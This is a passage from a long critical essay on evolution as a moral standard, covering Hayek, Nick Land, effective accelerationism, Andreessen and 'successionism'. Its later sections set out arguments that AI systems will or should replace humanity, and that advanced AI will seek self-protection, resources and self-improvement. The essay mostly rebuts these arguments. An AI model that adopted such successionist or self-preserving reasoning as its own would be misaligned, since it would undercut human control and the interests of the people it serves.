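In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made a more limited claim for evolution as a standard than Huxley or Richards did. His theory, which he had developed over several decades and most fully in the three volumes of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79), concerned rules rather than species or dispositions. Hayek fell ill before *The Fatal Conceit* was finished, and his editor, W. W. Bartley, prepared it for the publisher, so scholars disagree about how much of the wording is Hayek's.

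In Hayek's account, people first lived in small bands of hunters who knew one another and shared what they found. He thought they had instincts of solidarity and altruism towards the band, which people still have. Now and then a group broke with those instincts, usually without any plan. It might let a man keep a tool he had made, or let a stranger come and go unharmed because he brought salt. Such rules allowed people who had never met to trade. The groups that had them became richer, raised more children and took in outsiders, and other groups copied them. Over thousands of years, the rules of property, contract and honest dealing spread in this way, although most people disliked them and nobody understood what they did. Hayek wrote that "disliking these constraints so much, we hardly can be said to have selected them," and he thought the constraints had selected us.

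Hayek distinguished cultural evolution from biological evolution. People learn rules, and from many others besides their parents, so culture changes much faster than genes do, and each generation can pass on what it acquires. In his account, selection works mainly on whole groups. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, traces how he came to these ideas and counts them among his most controversial, partly because he defended group selection. Members who take help and give none are a less serious problem for Hayek than for Kropotkin, since villagers can punish cheats and make newcomers learn the rules. Hayek also denied that there are laws of history and criticised Marx and Comte for thinking that they could predict its stages, and he did not make the inevitability claim.

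The other half of his theory concerns knowledge. Suppose a frost kills half the olive trees in one region. The price of oil rises, and cooks a thousand miles away use less of it without having heard of the frost. To arrange the same result, an official would have to know about every grove and kitchen, and much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Hayek concluded that no planner could have designed such an order or could replace it. The "fatal conceit" of his title is the belief that people can use reason, which developed within these traditions, to design better ones from scratch.

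### What the case for inherited rules rests on

Hayek anticipated the objection of Moore's followers by quoting Bertrand Russell, who argued that if evolutionary ethics were sound, people ought not to care what course evolution takes, since whatever happens will be proved best. Hayek called this a misunderstanding. He said he did not claim that the traditions produced by group selection are necessarily good, any more than he claimed that other long-lived things, "such as cockroaches, have moral value". The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2013) groups this with other denials in the same book, including Hayek's statements that evolution "cannot be just" and that the selection of habits had little if anything to do with producing happiness.

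So he rejected the identity claim as firmly as Spencer had, and more consistently. What he said next shows what his case for inherited rules does rest on:

1. Without the rules of property and trade, people could not feed anything like the present population of the world.
2. So giving them up would bring poverty and death to a large part of mankind.
3. That would be terrible.
4. So people should not give them up.

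The third line is the value premise, and almost everyone accepts it. Hayek insisted that he disagreed with socialists about the first line, which is a matter of fact. He granted that if central direction could produce as much as the market does, how to distribute the product would be a serious moral question. He could hardly have said this if he thought the market order was right because it had prevailed.

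The evidence for the first line is fairly good, and it has little to do with the hunters and the salt. After 1945, Germany and Korea were each divided between a government that kept private property and market prices and one that largely abolished them. Both sides shared a language and much the same traditions, yet within a few decades the planned halves were far poorer. This is strong evidence against abolishing markets but much weaker evidence for keeping any one inherited rule, because West Germany did very well with a large welfare state, public pensions and powerful unions.

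Hayek needed the history of selection to defend particular rules. He said that it can't prove that market institutions are superior, but that it shifts "the benefit of the doubt to established rules" and puts the burden of proof on reformers. This is a cautious form of the indicator claim. Villagers may leave the trees on a steep hillside because they believe a spirit lives there, and the roots may stop the hill from sliding onto their houses. A reformer who sees only the superstition will cut the trees down. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a comment on the book, rightly finds his argument convincing as a plea for intellectual modesty.

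How much benefit of the doubt a rule deserves is a separate question. Hayek's first example of an extended order is the Mediterranean world of the Greeks and Romans, where he says people first established the right to dispose of their own property. Much of that property was slaves. By 1780 slavery had lasted for thousands of years, in rich and poor societies alike, so under Hayek's presumption in favor of inherited rules, the abolitionists had to prove their case. They could do it, but people remained enslaved in the meantime. A rule's long record shows at most that it didn't destroy the groups that kept it, not that it helped them or how it affected members who had no say in it. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China and then disappeared within a few generations, and nobody has found that it had a hidden benefit.

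Long survival can't be Hayek's test of a good institution, because he counts the state socialism of ancient Egypt as a failure. He says that Egypt grew great on private property and later fell under a kind of state socialism that prevailed for two thousand years. Few institutions have lasted longer, but Hayek calls the result stagnant. He explains such cases as coercion by governments that interfered with the process of selection. But governments and armies have always been among the ways in which one set of rules replaces another, and if Hayek counts only the victories he approves of, he is not really using victory as evidence. By 1988 about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments. If the spread of a system were evidence in its favour, this would have been evidence for socialism.

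Hayek partly recognized this. He wrote that evolved rules are open to criticism, since coercion has often interfered, and that "economic analysis" must show how spontaneous rules help people survive. But in that case the analysis separates the good rules from the bad, and their age only suggests where to begin. According to *Hayek and the Forces of History*, critics usually ask whether his theory requires people to stay passive in the face of cultural evolution. Hayek answered that he opposed only redesigning a whole tradition, and that people may improve it piece by piece, testing each rule for consistency with the others. He gave patents and copyright as examples.

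That is a reasonable position, although it leaves open how large a piece may be. Overcoming Bias' *More Fatal Conceits* points out that Hayek seems content to let people use reason to direct big firms. A large company may plan the work of several hundred thousand people, more than some countries have. He could reply that market selection shrinks a badly planned company as its customers leave, while a badly planned country keeps its citizens. This reply defends the process claim better than anything in his account of the distant past, because it identifies the check on bad planning. It also suggests that steering does less harm wherever people can leave.

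### Whether numbers became the standard

Hayek's theory says that rules spread because the groups that follow them grow in population and wealth. This explanation, whether true or false, isn't a moral claim. In his chapter on population, however, Hayek seems to treat growth as an achievement. He says that capitalism gave the proletariat life, and that what people most owe to the morals of capitalists is "their very lives".

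He was answering the complaint that growing populations make people poorer, and his arithmetic is correct. Suppose a town has 10 rich households with an income of 100 each and 50 poor ones with 20 each. The average income is about 33. A generation later it has 12 rich households with 110 each and 150 poor ones with 22 each. Incomes in both groups have risen by a tenth, but the average has fallen to about 29 because there are so many more poor households. Someone who looked only at the average would think the town had become poorer.

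But Hayek goes further and says that the process benefited the poor more than the rich, and he counts among the benefits that millions of people lived who otherwise would not have. If a change of rules would starve people who are now alive, that is a reason against the change that doesn't depend on a theory of evolution. The claim that people gained by being born is different, because if they had never been born, nobody would have missed out.

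In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that if an outcome is better whenever it contains more total well-being, then for any population of very happy people, there is a better outcome with an enormously larger population whose lives are all barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers accept it, but they do so after arguing about the value of lives, and Hayek offers no such argument.

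Growth is a poor measure of how good a people's rules are. Suppose two peoples of 1,000 each settle in neighbouring valleys. One marries off its girls at fourteen, whatever they want, and grows by 1% a year. The other lets women choose when to marry, and grows by 0.5%. After 500 years, if there is enough land, the first people number about 145,000 and the second about 12,000. The first set of rules wins because the girls have no choice. The Shakers, an American religious community that forbade its members to have children, fell from several thousand people in the nineteenth century to a handful. Their rules have nearly died out, but that does not show whether the Shakers lived well.

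Hayek didn't value population size for its own sake or think that people should try to maximise it. He expected population growth to slow as poor countries became richer, and he wrote that rich countries have no more duty to promote it elsewhere than a right to prevent it. He warned against aid that would help people to multiply in places such as the Sahel, where he saw little prospect that they could feed themselves.

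Still, Hayek left himself few other ways to say what is good about the order he was defending. He denied that selection had aimed at happiness, and he thought it senseless to ask whether market results are just or reward merit. He could still praise wealth and the number of people it keeps alive, but in his theory these same two things decide which rules win. He says that the morality of property and trade isn't "justified" by the fact that it lets people survive, then adds that "there is something perhaps to be said for that". I agree, if the people who survive have lives worth living. A reviewer in Regulation (2018) worried that on Hayek's view individuals could be sacrificed to the existing order, and complained that he doesn't really consider what to do when an evolved tradition conflicts with someone's liberty. If a girl of thirteen in the valley with the higher birth rate didn't want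 to marry, the growth of her people would give Hayek no reason to take her side.

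## Nick Land and effective accelerationism, 1994–2026

Hayek admired markets because nobody had designed them and because he thought they kept billions of people alive. The English philosopher Nick Land shared his interest in unplanned order but didn't think it had to serve people. Land taught at the University of Warwick until he resigned in 1998. The art journal e-flux traces his work to cybernetics, complexity science, rave culture and cyberpunk novels. In 1972 the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had suggested that revolutionaries might push the movement of the market further instead of resisting it, and Land took up the idea. According to *Editors Intro Fanged Noumena* (2015), the introduction to his collected writings, he outraged Marxists by urging an "ever more uninhibited marketization" of the forces that were tearing society down. This way of thinking became known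 as accelerationism.

### Capitalism as an intelligence

Cybernetics is the study of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room at about the same temperature, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces positive feedback, in which each sound comes back louder until the system howls. Land thought capitalism worked by positive feedback. Firms spend their profits on better machines, which bring in more profit, and engineers use today's computers to design faster ones. He called whatever held this process back the "human security system".

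Land thought people's wants had come to serve the growth of capitalism, although most people would say it exists to give them what they want. A family bakery that spends its profits on holidays will lose customers to one that spends them on ovens, so after enough years the surviving bakeries belong to people who treat holidays as a cost. Across the economy, firms try different methods and competition preserves the profitable ones. Land therefore regarded capitalism as an intelligence that was improving itself, and he expected it eventually to build machines that could do without people.

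In the essay "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* compares this to the *Terminator* films, in which a future AI sends agents back in time to secure its own existence. Taken literally, Land's description means that later events cause earlier ones, for which there is no evidence. It may mean only that history makes sense when viewed from its end. A historian living among intelligent machines could trace them back to the power loom and the stock exchange, but only by leaving out the inventions that led elsewhere, and this would not show that the machines had caused those earlier developments.

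The part about bakeries is sound and agrees with economists' findings about which investors survive, but it doesn't show that capitalism has a goal. So far, the final buyers have been people, and if they spent their money on opera instead of computers, investment would move to opera.

Land also coined the word "hyperstition" for "fictions that make themselves real". For example, a false rumour that a bank is failing can make depositors withdraw their money until it does fail. If accelerationism works like this, that weakens Land's frequent claim that it is inevitable, because it would depend on people acting on it, as a bank run depends on depositors acting on the rumour.

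Anyone who wants to side with the winner has to predict who will win, and Land's forecasts have a mixed record. In 1994 he praised neural networks, which learn from examples, over programs whose rules people write by hand, and he was right about which would succeed. But according to Compact, he told the Guardian in 1995 to expect an upheaval in 1996, which did not come. The research group he had co-founded at Warwick hoped for another when computers' calendars reached the year 2000, but the dot-com crash came instead.

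### "Hell-Baked"

In the 2010s Land lived in Shanghai and wrote a blog that became a centre of neoreaction, a right-wing movement hostile to democracy and equality. In a post called "Hell-Baked" he did what almost nobody in the earlier debates had done and accepted the label "social Darwinist" for his own view. He defined it as the proposition that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". His argument goes roughly like this:

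1. Everything people value came from selection, which worked by killing off most of what it tried.
2. Whatever selection spares, whether a gene or a society, degenerates.
3. People are products of selection, so they have no position outside it from which to judge it.
4. So the only future worth anything is one in which the culling continues.

Land summed up the first point by writing that "everything of value has been built in Hell". This is a fair enough account of eyes and brains, but it is much less accurate about a symphony or a bridge, because a composer who throws away ten drafts selects among them without any deaths. T. H. Huxley had made a similar point with the example of a gardener who improves his plants by choosing among them.

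The second point has some support too. Cave fish have lost their eyes, partly because mutations that damage sight no longer harm them. But Spencer's parasites lost their organs under selection as strong as ever, so selection destroys complex structures as well as building them. Human history doesn't fit Land's law very well either. Around 1800 about two children in five died before they were five, and in rich countries today fewer than one in a hundred do. The survivors are taller and healthier than their ancestors. Land could answer that food and medicine account for these gains while harmful mutations slowly build up, as some geneticists expect. Even so, he would have to weigh a slow and uncertain decline against the deaths of two children in five.

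The third point creates a problem for Land himself. If people can't judge the results of selection, he can't call them valuable or say that societies degenerate when selection eases. Both claims require a standard of value, and he uses one throughout. He seems to admire complexity and intelligence, as many people do, but the fact that they survived selection doesn't explain why they are admirable.

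"Hell-Baked" makes a grim version of the process claim, that only ruthless competition produces anything good, and adds an inevitability claim, that nobody can escape that competition. It doesn't make the identity claim, since Land calls the process Hell and expects the result to be horrible. Governments that vaccinate children have already spared many of them from this process, which counts against the inevitability claim.

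In another political post, discussed in *Invaders from the Future*, Land divided humanity into "nerds", whose skills the economy needs, and the "obsolescing" masses. This is Carnegie's argument about the talent for organisation, applied to programmers instead of steelmakers. But Land expects machines to take over programmers' work too, so their high rank can't last.

### Whether every intelligence wants the same thing

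The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the view that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than any person could devote itself to making paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that most advanced AI systems would nonetheless share certain drives, such as protecting themselves, gathering resources and improving their own abilities, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom treats these drives as means to other goals, but Land thinks they are the only real ends.

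Land argues from natural history. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value," he wrote, meaning that every final goal began as a means to something else and then outgrew it. The taste for sugar, for example, helped people's ancestors find ripe fruit, and now people eat sweets with no thought of survival. But the same process can turn means into many different ends. Curiosity may have started as a way of finding food, and it now leads people to play chess, collect stamps and study history. That variety is closer to what Bostrom's thesis predicts than to Land's single goal.

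Land relies more on competition. He argues that an intelligence that spends everything on improving itself will beat one that spends some of its effort on anything else. Suppose two machines start with equal resources and can each grow by 20% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other first spends 1% of its resources each year on paperclips. After a hundred years the paperclip-maker's share of their combined resources has fallen from 50% to about 27%, and after five hundred years it is below 1%. The argument therefore has some force, but a clever paperclip-maker would foresee this and put off making paperclips until its rival was no longer a threat. Until then it would behave just like its rival, and afterwards its goal would still be to make paperclips. Land has shown that self-improvement is a useful means to nearly any goal, a point Omohundro had already made.

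A machine that gets better at forecasting storms may not get better at persuading people, so calling it more intelligent requires a standard for which improvements count. Land can use competitive success as that standard, but then "the most intelligent system will win" is true by definition.

Land concludes that goodness is self-improvement. In a post on intelligence and the good, he wrote that even the most confused struggle towards greater intelligence is "immanently 'good' (self-improving)". Moore's open question applies to this claim. One can agree that a team that designs ever better nerve gases and learns from every batch is improving itself, and still ask whether its work is good.

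Land's best argument adapts a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can see that he would then kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who had taken it could follow the reasoning behind the change. Land thinks that refusing this pill means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to what is right, and that this is self-undermining, since Gandhi would need his intelligence to decide not to trust intelligence.

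Land is right that people shouldn't fix their present values permanently. Many people in the eighteenth century changed their minds about slavery after thinking hard about it, and it was better that they did. But Gandhi can be cautious about the pill without refusing to think. He can study for another ten years, ask what became of others who took it, or start with a small dose that wears off. If the pill did leave him cleverer and eager to kill, his greater intelligence would not be enough to show that his new view was correct. He might have learned something about ethics, or the pill might have damaged his sympathy.

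Land ends the argument by saying that the practical question is who will win, the people who put thought first or the people who limit it. Here he moves from the identity claim to the inevitability claim. His readers had asked why they should want minds like this, and predicting that such minds will prevail doesn't answer them.

### The 2022 notes

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter in 2022. The best known called himself Beff Jezos, and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a chip company, Extropic. He set out the movement's reasoning in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which credits Land in a footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The argument has five steps:

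1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself so as to absorb and dissipate that energy better. Verdon takes this from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. So the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. Life and intelligence are examples.
3. Markets are another example. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation.
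4. According to Fisher's theorem, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so people must preserve variance, and central control destroys it.
5. So people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process to go faster.

### What England showed

England's work attracted attention before e/acc existed. Scientific American reported his view that the origin and evolution of life should be "as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill", though he is more cautious in his papers.

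England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012) derives the least heat that a living thing must give off when it copies itself. The minimum rises with the speed of copying and the durability of the copy, because quick changes that are hard to undo must release more heat. England tested the result on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide in 20 minutes, although the chemical bonds that hold its proteins together would last about 600 years on their own. The minimum is about 85 units of thermal energy per bond. The bacterium gives off about 220, less than three times the minimum.

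The same calculation explains why one small self-copying molecule can be made of RNA but not DNA. To double in an hour, the RNA version has to give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and its chemical reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer, which would raise the minimum to 16, more than the reaction can supply.

England's results give the minimum energy that self-replication must dissipate. They give no reason to think that replicators that dissipate more are more likely to succeed. In fact, England thought it remarkable that the bacterium he examined wasted so little energy.

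Verdon's first step relies on a later paper. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, started from an equation that the physicist Gavin Crooks had published in 1999:

probability of a path / probability of the same path in reverse = exp(heat released / kT)

Here kT is the typical thermal energy at temperature T, and any outside force must also run backwards on the reverse path. If a change releases 10 kT of heat, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. England proposed that outside energy can push a group of particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and that if the energy then escapes as heat, it can't push them back. Changes that happen while the particles are absorbing energy well are therefore the hardest to undo. Over time such changes should accumulate, and the particles will look as though something had fitted them to their surroundings.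 He called this dissipative adaptation.

One of his examples is an experiment in which chemists shook a solution of small molecules for days. The molecules formed rings, and the rings stacked into fibres that grew at their ends. Rings of seven molecules normally grew into fibres faster. But fibres made from rings of six snapped more readily when shaken, which gave them more ends to grow from and let them compete.

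The equation compares a path only with its own reverse. Suppose some particles can move from arrangement A to B, releasing 10 kT, or from A to C, releasing 2 kT. The move to B is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and the move to C only about 7 times. But within the next hour the chance of moving to B may be one in a million, and the chance of moving to C one in ten. The particles will then very probably go to C, which releases less heat. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), this limitation is one reason the concept is "still somewhat controversial".

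England knew about the gap and filled it by assuming that a complicated system has a vast number of arrangements that are equally easy to reach. He called this "a speculative hypothesis that must be tested empirically in particular systems". In a passage that a commenter reproduces in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he also remarked that the idea should by then seem too simple to be true. In his first step, Verdon therefore states England's conjecture about some systems as a general law.

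### From dissipation to the "will of the universe"

Even if England's conjecture were true everywhere, the second step would not follow. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), an earlier paper from England's group, presents an argument that deliberately leaves out self-replication and natural selection, so it can't by itself explain why living things replicate. Natural selection explains that more simply, and it often favors organisms that use less energy. Cave fish without eyes, for example, save the energy that eyes would use.

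It is also doubtful that life and intelligence are the best ways to dissipate energy. A meadow reflects about a quarter of the sunlight that falls on it, while fresh tarmac reflects about a twentieth and turns the rest into heat. If the universe favoured whatever dissipates the most energy, it would therefore favour tarmac over meadows.

Verdon avoids this conclusion by switching from entropy to "utility". In his second step, matter converts free energy into entropy, but when he later describes the will of the universe, civilisations convert free energy into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity that a furnace produces as readily as a hospital, whereas utility depends on what is useful to somebody and does not appear in England's or Crooks's equations. The switch is the bridge premise, and Verdon gives no argument for it.

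The third step, about markets, is an analogy. Crooks's equation describes particles jostling in contact with a source of heat, and nobody has derived market prices from it. Markets select for profit, which sometimes goes with using less energy. LED lamps, for example, have replaced filament bulbs while using a small fraction of the electricity for the same light. Cheaper light does lead people to install more lamps, and the world uses more energy every decade, as Verdon could reply. But people buy lamps to see by, and they would be pleased to do so with no waste heat. Verdon's own company, Extropic, is also trying to do the same work with less energy. In October 2025 it claimed that its design could match a graphics chip on a simple image task with about 10,000 times less energy.

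In the fourth step Verdon uses Fisher's theorem without Price's correction, which is that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness due directly to selection. He also confuses variance in fitness with useful variety. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow threefold and half twofold. The variance is 0.25. If a saboteur ruins the weaker half, so that they leave nothing behind, the variance rises to 2.25 and the average then improves much faster, from 1.5 to 3. But no firm does better than before. The industry needs new firms that can grow more than threefold, and the theorem doesn't predict where those will come from.

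Competition also reduces variety, so someone who wanted to preserve it might support antitrust laws, but Verdon wants to leave the market to adapt by itself.

In the last step he asks people to follow the universe's will. He puts the phrase in quotation marks, presumably because he knows the universe has no will, and means a physical tendency. People can't disobey the second law of thermodynamics. Someone who lies in bed all day increases the world's entropy as surely as someone who builds a power station, so the law is no guide to what either of them should do. If he instead means a tendency that people can resist, as engineers resist rust by painting bridges, he has to explain why people shouldn't resist it.

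A reader commenting on the notes objected with the case of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. Verdon could answer that a living person does more for a growing civilisation than a dead one. But then her treatment would depend on how much she would add to the use of energy, and if she were 85 the doctor might be right not to treat her.

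### Unconscious intelligences

In the notes, Verdon also writes that nobody need worry about advanced machines replacing conscious beings with "zombies", which act intelligently but feel nothing. He says such machines will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. He gives no evidence for this beyond having earlier posited that intelligence reaches consciousness at a certain scale.

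In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. If such a machine is possible, it gathers exactly as many resources as its conscious twin, so it has no disadvantage. Verdon may instead mean that consciousness does a useful job which unconscious machines will do badly. That may be true, but engineers may find another way to do the job, just as they built aeroplanes that fly without feathers. Consciousness may even be a disadvantage. People who learn to type or drive, for example, get faster as they gradually stop attending to each movement.

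Life on earth doesn't suggest that unconscious things lose out to conscious ones. Plants make up about 80% of the mass of living things, and animals less than 1%. If Verdon compares only highly intelligent beings, he has evidence from one species on one planet, and nothing to compare it with. Even if conscious machines won in the end, unconscious ones might replace people first. The winners might also be miserable, since pain can be as useful in a competition as pleasure.

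### The case for growth without the physics

Verdon has a better argument than the one from thermodynamics. He says that officials have to work with simple models of a society that nobody can fully observe, that reports lose accuracy as they pass up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt or mistaken person at the top can ruin everything below. A system in which many people try different things can survive most of their mistakes. This is a process claim much like Hayek's, and it doesn't depend on physics.

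When the search for a Covid vaccine began in early 2020, for example, nobody knew which technology would work. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, gave up on both of its candidates in January 2021, while BioNTech and Moderna, two small companies using an almost untried method, succeeded. A planner who had relied only on the most experienced firm would have lost a year. But the American government paid for several of the attempts, and regulators required large trials to determine which vaccines had succeeded. If the firms had competed on advertising alone, Merck might have won.

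A simple rule can also be a good one. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer and left firms to find substitutes. They didn't need a model of the whole economy to do this, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Verdon says that accurate control of a complex society is practically impossible. He is right about running everything from one office, but this doesn't show that a particular safety rule will fail.

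Growth has also accompanied large gains in welfare. The share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to less than a tenth by 2019, and much of that came from growth in China and India after their governments loosened their control of the economy. Anyone who wants to slow growth should have to explain what will happen to the people who are still poor. Growth wasn't the only cause of gains in welfare, though. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the rise in the world's life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and he attributed most of the rest to things such as better public health. This is still a strong argument for growth, but it judges growth by whether people live longer and better, so it would count against any future growth that made people's lives worse.

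### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought some of these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He listed Land, Hayek and Beff Jezos among the movement's "patron saints", and took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. Land had argued for thirty years that this machine does not serve humans, but Andreessen wrote that it "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it works for us.

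Andreessen's main argument is therefore the process claim, which he defends by appealing to human welfare. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of what they invent, while the rest goes to everyone else, mostly as lower prices. This is a good answer to people who think technology enriches only its owners, but an average over past inventions is little evidence of whether a given new one will be safe. Some of his rhetoric goes further than his argument. He says that societies, like sharks, grow or die, which is false, since many societies lived for centuries with hardly any growth.

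Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls this "a form of murder". The first claim may well be true. If a new technique would cure a disease that kills 1,000 people a month, a six-month delay means 6,000 more deaths. But the calculation also has to include the people whom a hasty release would kill. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. In countries that had approved it, more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. Regulators also sometimes delay good drugs, and people die as a result. Someone has to estimate both risks each time, and Andreessen's manifesto treats the people who do this, in fields such as risk management and tech ethics, as part of a campaign against progress.

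### Politics since 2025

In Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, a former student of Land's described him as one of the bloggers who influenced Steve Bannon, the strategist in Donald Trump's first White House. Since Trump's return to office in 2025, according to Compact, his inner circle has included factions much like those Land saw among neoreactionaries: religious conservatives, ethno-nationalists and people from the technology industry. This resemblance doesn't show that anyone in the White House drew on Land's ideas. When the magazine asked Land how much influence he had in Silicon Valley, he said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there.

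Andreessen's influence is easier to trace. He backed Trump in 2024 and advised his transition. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety, and the following month Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Accelerationists had asked for these policies, but Vance defended them by citing jobs, American leadership and the danger of rules that favour big companies. He did not mention thermodynamics. His reasons can be debated in the ordinary way, for example by asking whether the jobs will come.

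Land was surprised when his old allies came close to power by winning an election, because in the 2010s he had told his readers to leave politics alone and look for ways out of it. He told Compact that he had gone "back to the drawing board" and could claim no prophetic vindication. He was more confident about AI. He called large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a triumph of liberal technology, because engineers train them instead of programming them and nobody knows exactly what goes on inside. He is partly right, since the models learn their abilities from data without anyone writing the rules. But a single company chooses the data, pays for the computers and trains the model further to behave as its managers want, so it has a good deal of control from the top.

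Land now describes the process in religious terms. Bernard Mandeville and Adam Smith argued that private greed can produce public benefits, and Land compares this to the devil in Goethe's *Faust*, who always intends evil and always brings about good. When the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worried that demons were behind AI, Land replied that it would be heresy to think God's plan could be thrown off course. Mandeville and Smith gave reasons why greed would sometimes help other people, so an economist can look for cases where it doesn't, such as a dye works that poisons a river. In Land's version, no such case could count as a failure, because the poisoned river would also be part of the plan. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), describes a position that "immunizes itself against reasons", as this one does. Land's position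 also gives accelerationists no support, because a government that halted AI development would be carrying out the plan too.

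## The case for accepting machine successors, 1988–2026

Land expected machines to do without people and did not regret it. Other writers hold a similar view without his talk of invasions from the future. They think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI systems to replace humanity, a position its critics call successionism. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* divides accelerationists into optimists, who assume technology always helps people, and "honest extinctionists", who expect machines to replace people and see no point in holding back.

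Successionists argue from fitness or from merit. Suppose a machine outdid human beings at everything and took over the earth, but had no feelings or experiences. Someone who argues from fitness would have no complaint, because the more capable thing would have won. It would be a catastrophe to someone who argues from merit and accepts a successor only if it has something worth caring about, such as consciousness.

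### Moravec's "mind children"

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University gave the fitness argument its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit genes from their parents and culture from everyone around them. Culture has depended on human brains, but machines store and process more of it every year. In passages that organism.earth reprints, Moravec predicts that machines will eventually maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

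Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, supported the forecast with a calculation. The retina sends about a million signals towards the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions per signal to do the same work, or a billion a second. He took the whole brain to do about 10,000 times as much as the retina, or 10 trillion instructions a second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. Supercomputers reached it by 2002, sooner than he expected. Robots have developed more slowly than he expected. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, but the household robots people bought in those years were mostly vacuum cleaners.

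None of this shows that people should welcome the takeover. Moravec came closest to arguing that they should in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University. He said evolution had fitted people for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but they now lived among millions of strangers, like animals that have had to learn circus tricks. One remedy, he said, was to build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions". But people built cities to live in, so if cities suit them badly, it makes more sense to change the cities than to replace the people.

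Moravec's case rested on more than competitive success, though. He called evolution blind and said that people now had enough foresight to guide it a little. He wanted them to use that foresight to gain more of it, a goal he chose rather than inferred from who was winning. In 1989 he also described the disappointment of spending a long life "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby talk, so he looked for ways people could transfer their minds into machines and take part. His search for them suggests he thought something would be lost when machines took over.

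### Sutton and the next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, and in September 2025 he set out his argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast:

1. No government or organisation can settle for all of humanity how to run the world.
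2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four steps of the argument, but they are less certain than Sutton says. Countries can sometimes hold back a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Nobody is known to have cloned a human since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, partly because many governments banned it. AI would be harder to stop because it is far more useful to those who build it. Intelligence doesn't always bring power either, since many brilliant mathematicians work for people who are worse at mathematics. Sutton's case is stronger when the gap in intelligence is wide. Chimpanzees are clever,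 but their survival depends largely on what humans decide. Succession may well happen if nobody prevents it.

Sutton grants that succession could turn out well or badly, so its inevitability can't be what makes it good. One of his other reasons for feeling positive about it is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligent machines would be a great success in that effort. This is a reason to be proud of the research, but it would apply equally if people stayed in charge of the machines.

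Sutton also asks his listeners to set their humanity aside and "take the point of view of the universe". From there he sees four great stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds will be able to understand and redesign one another. Henry Sidgwick used nearly the same phrase in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) to mean that one person's good counts for no more than anyone else's, a moral rule that protects whoever stands to lose. Sutton uses it to put events in order, but their order doesn't make the later ones better. For example, the sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years and probably swallow the earth, and that new stage won't be an improvement just because it comes later.

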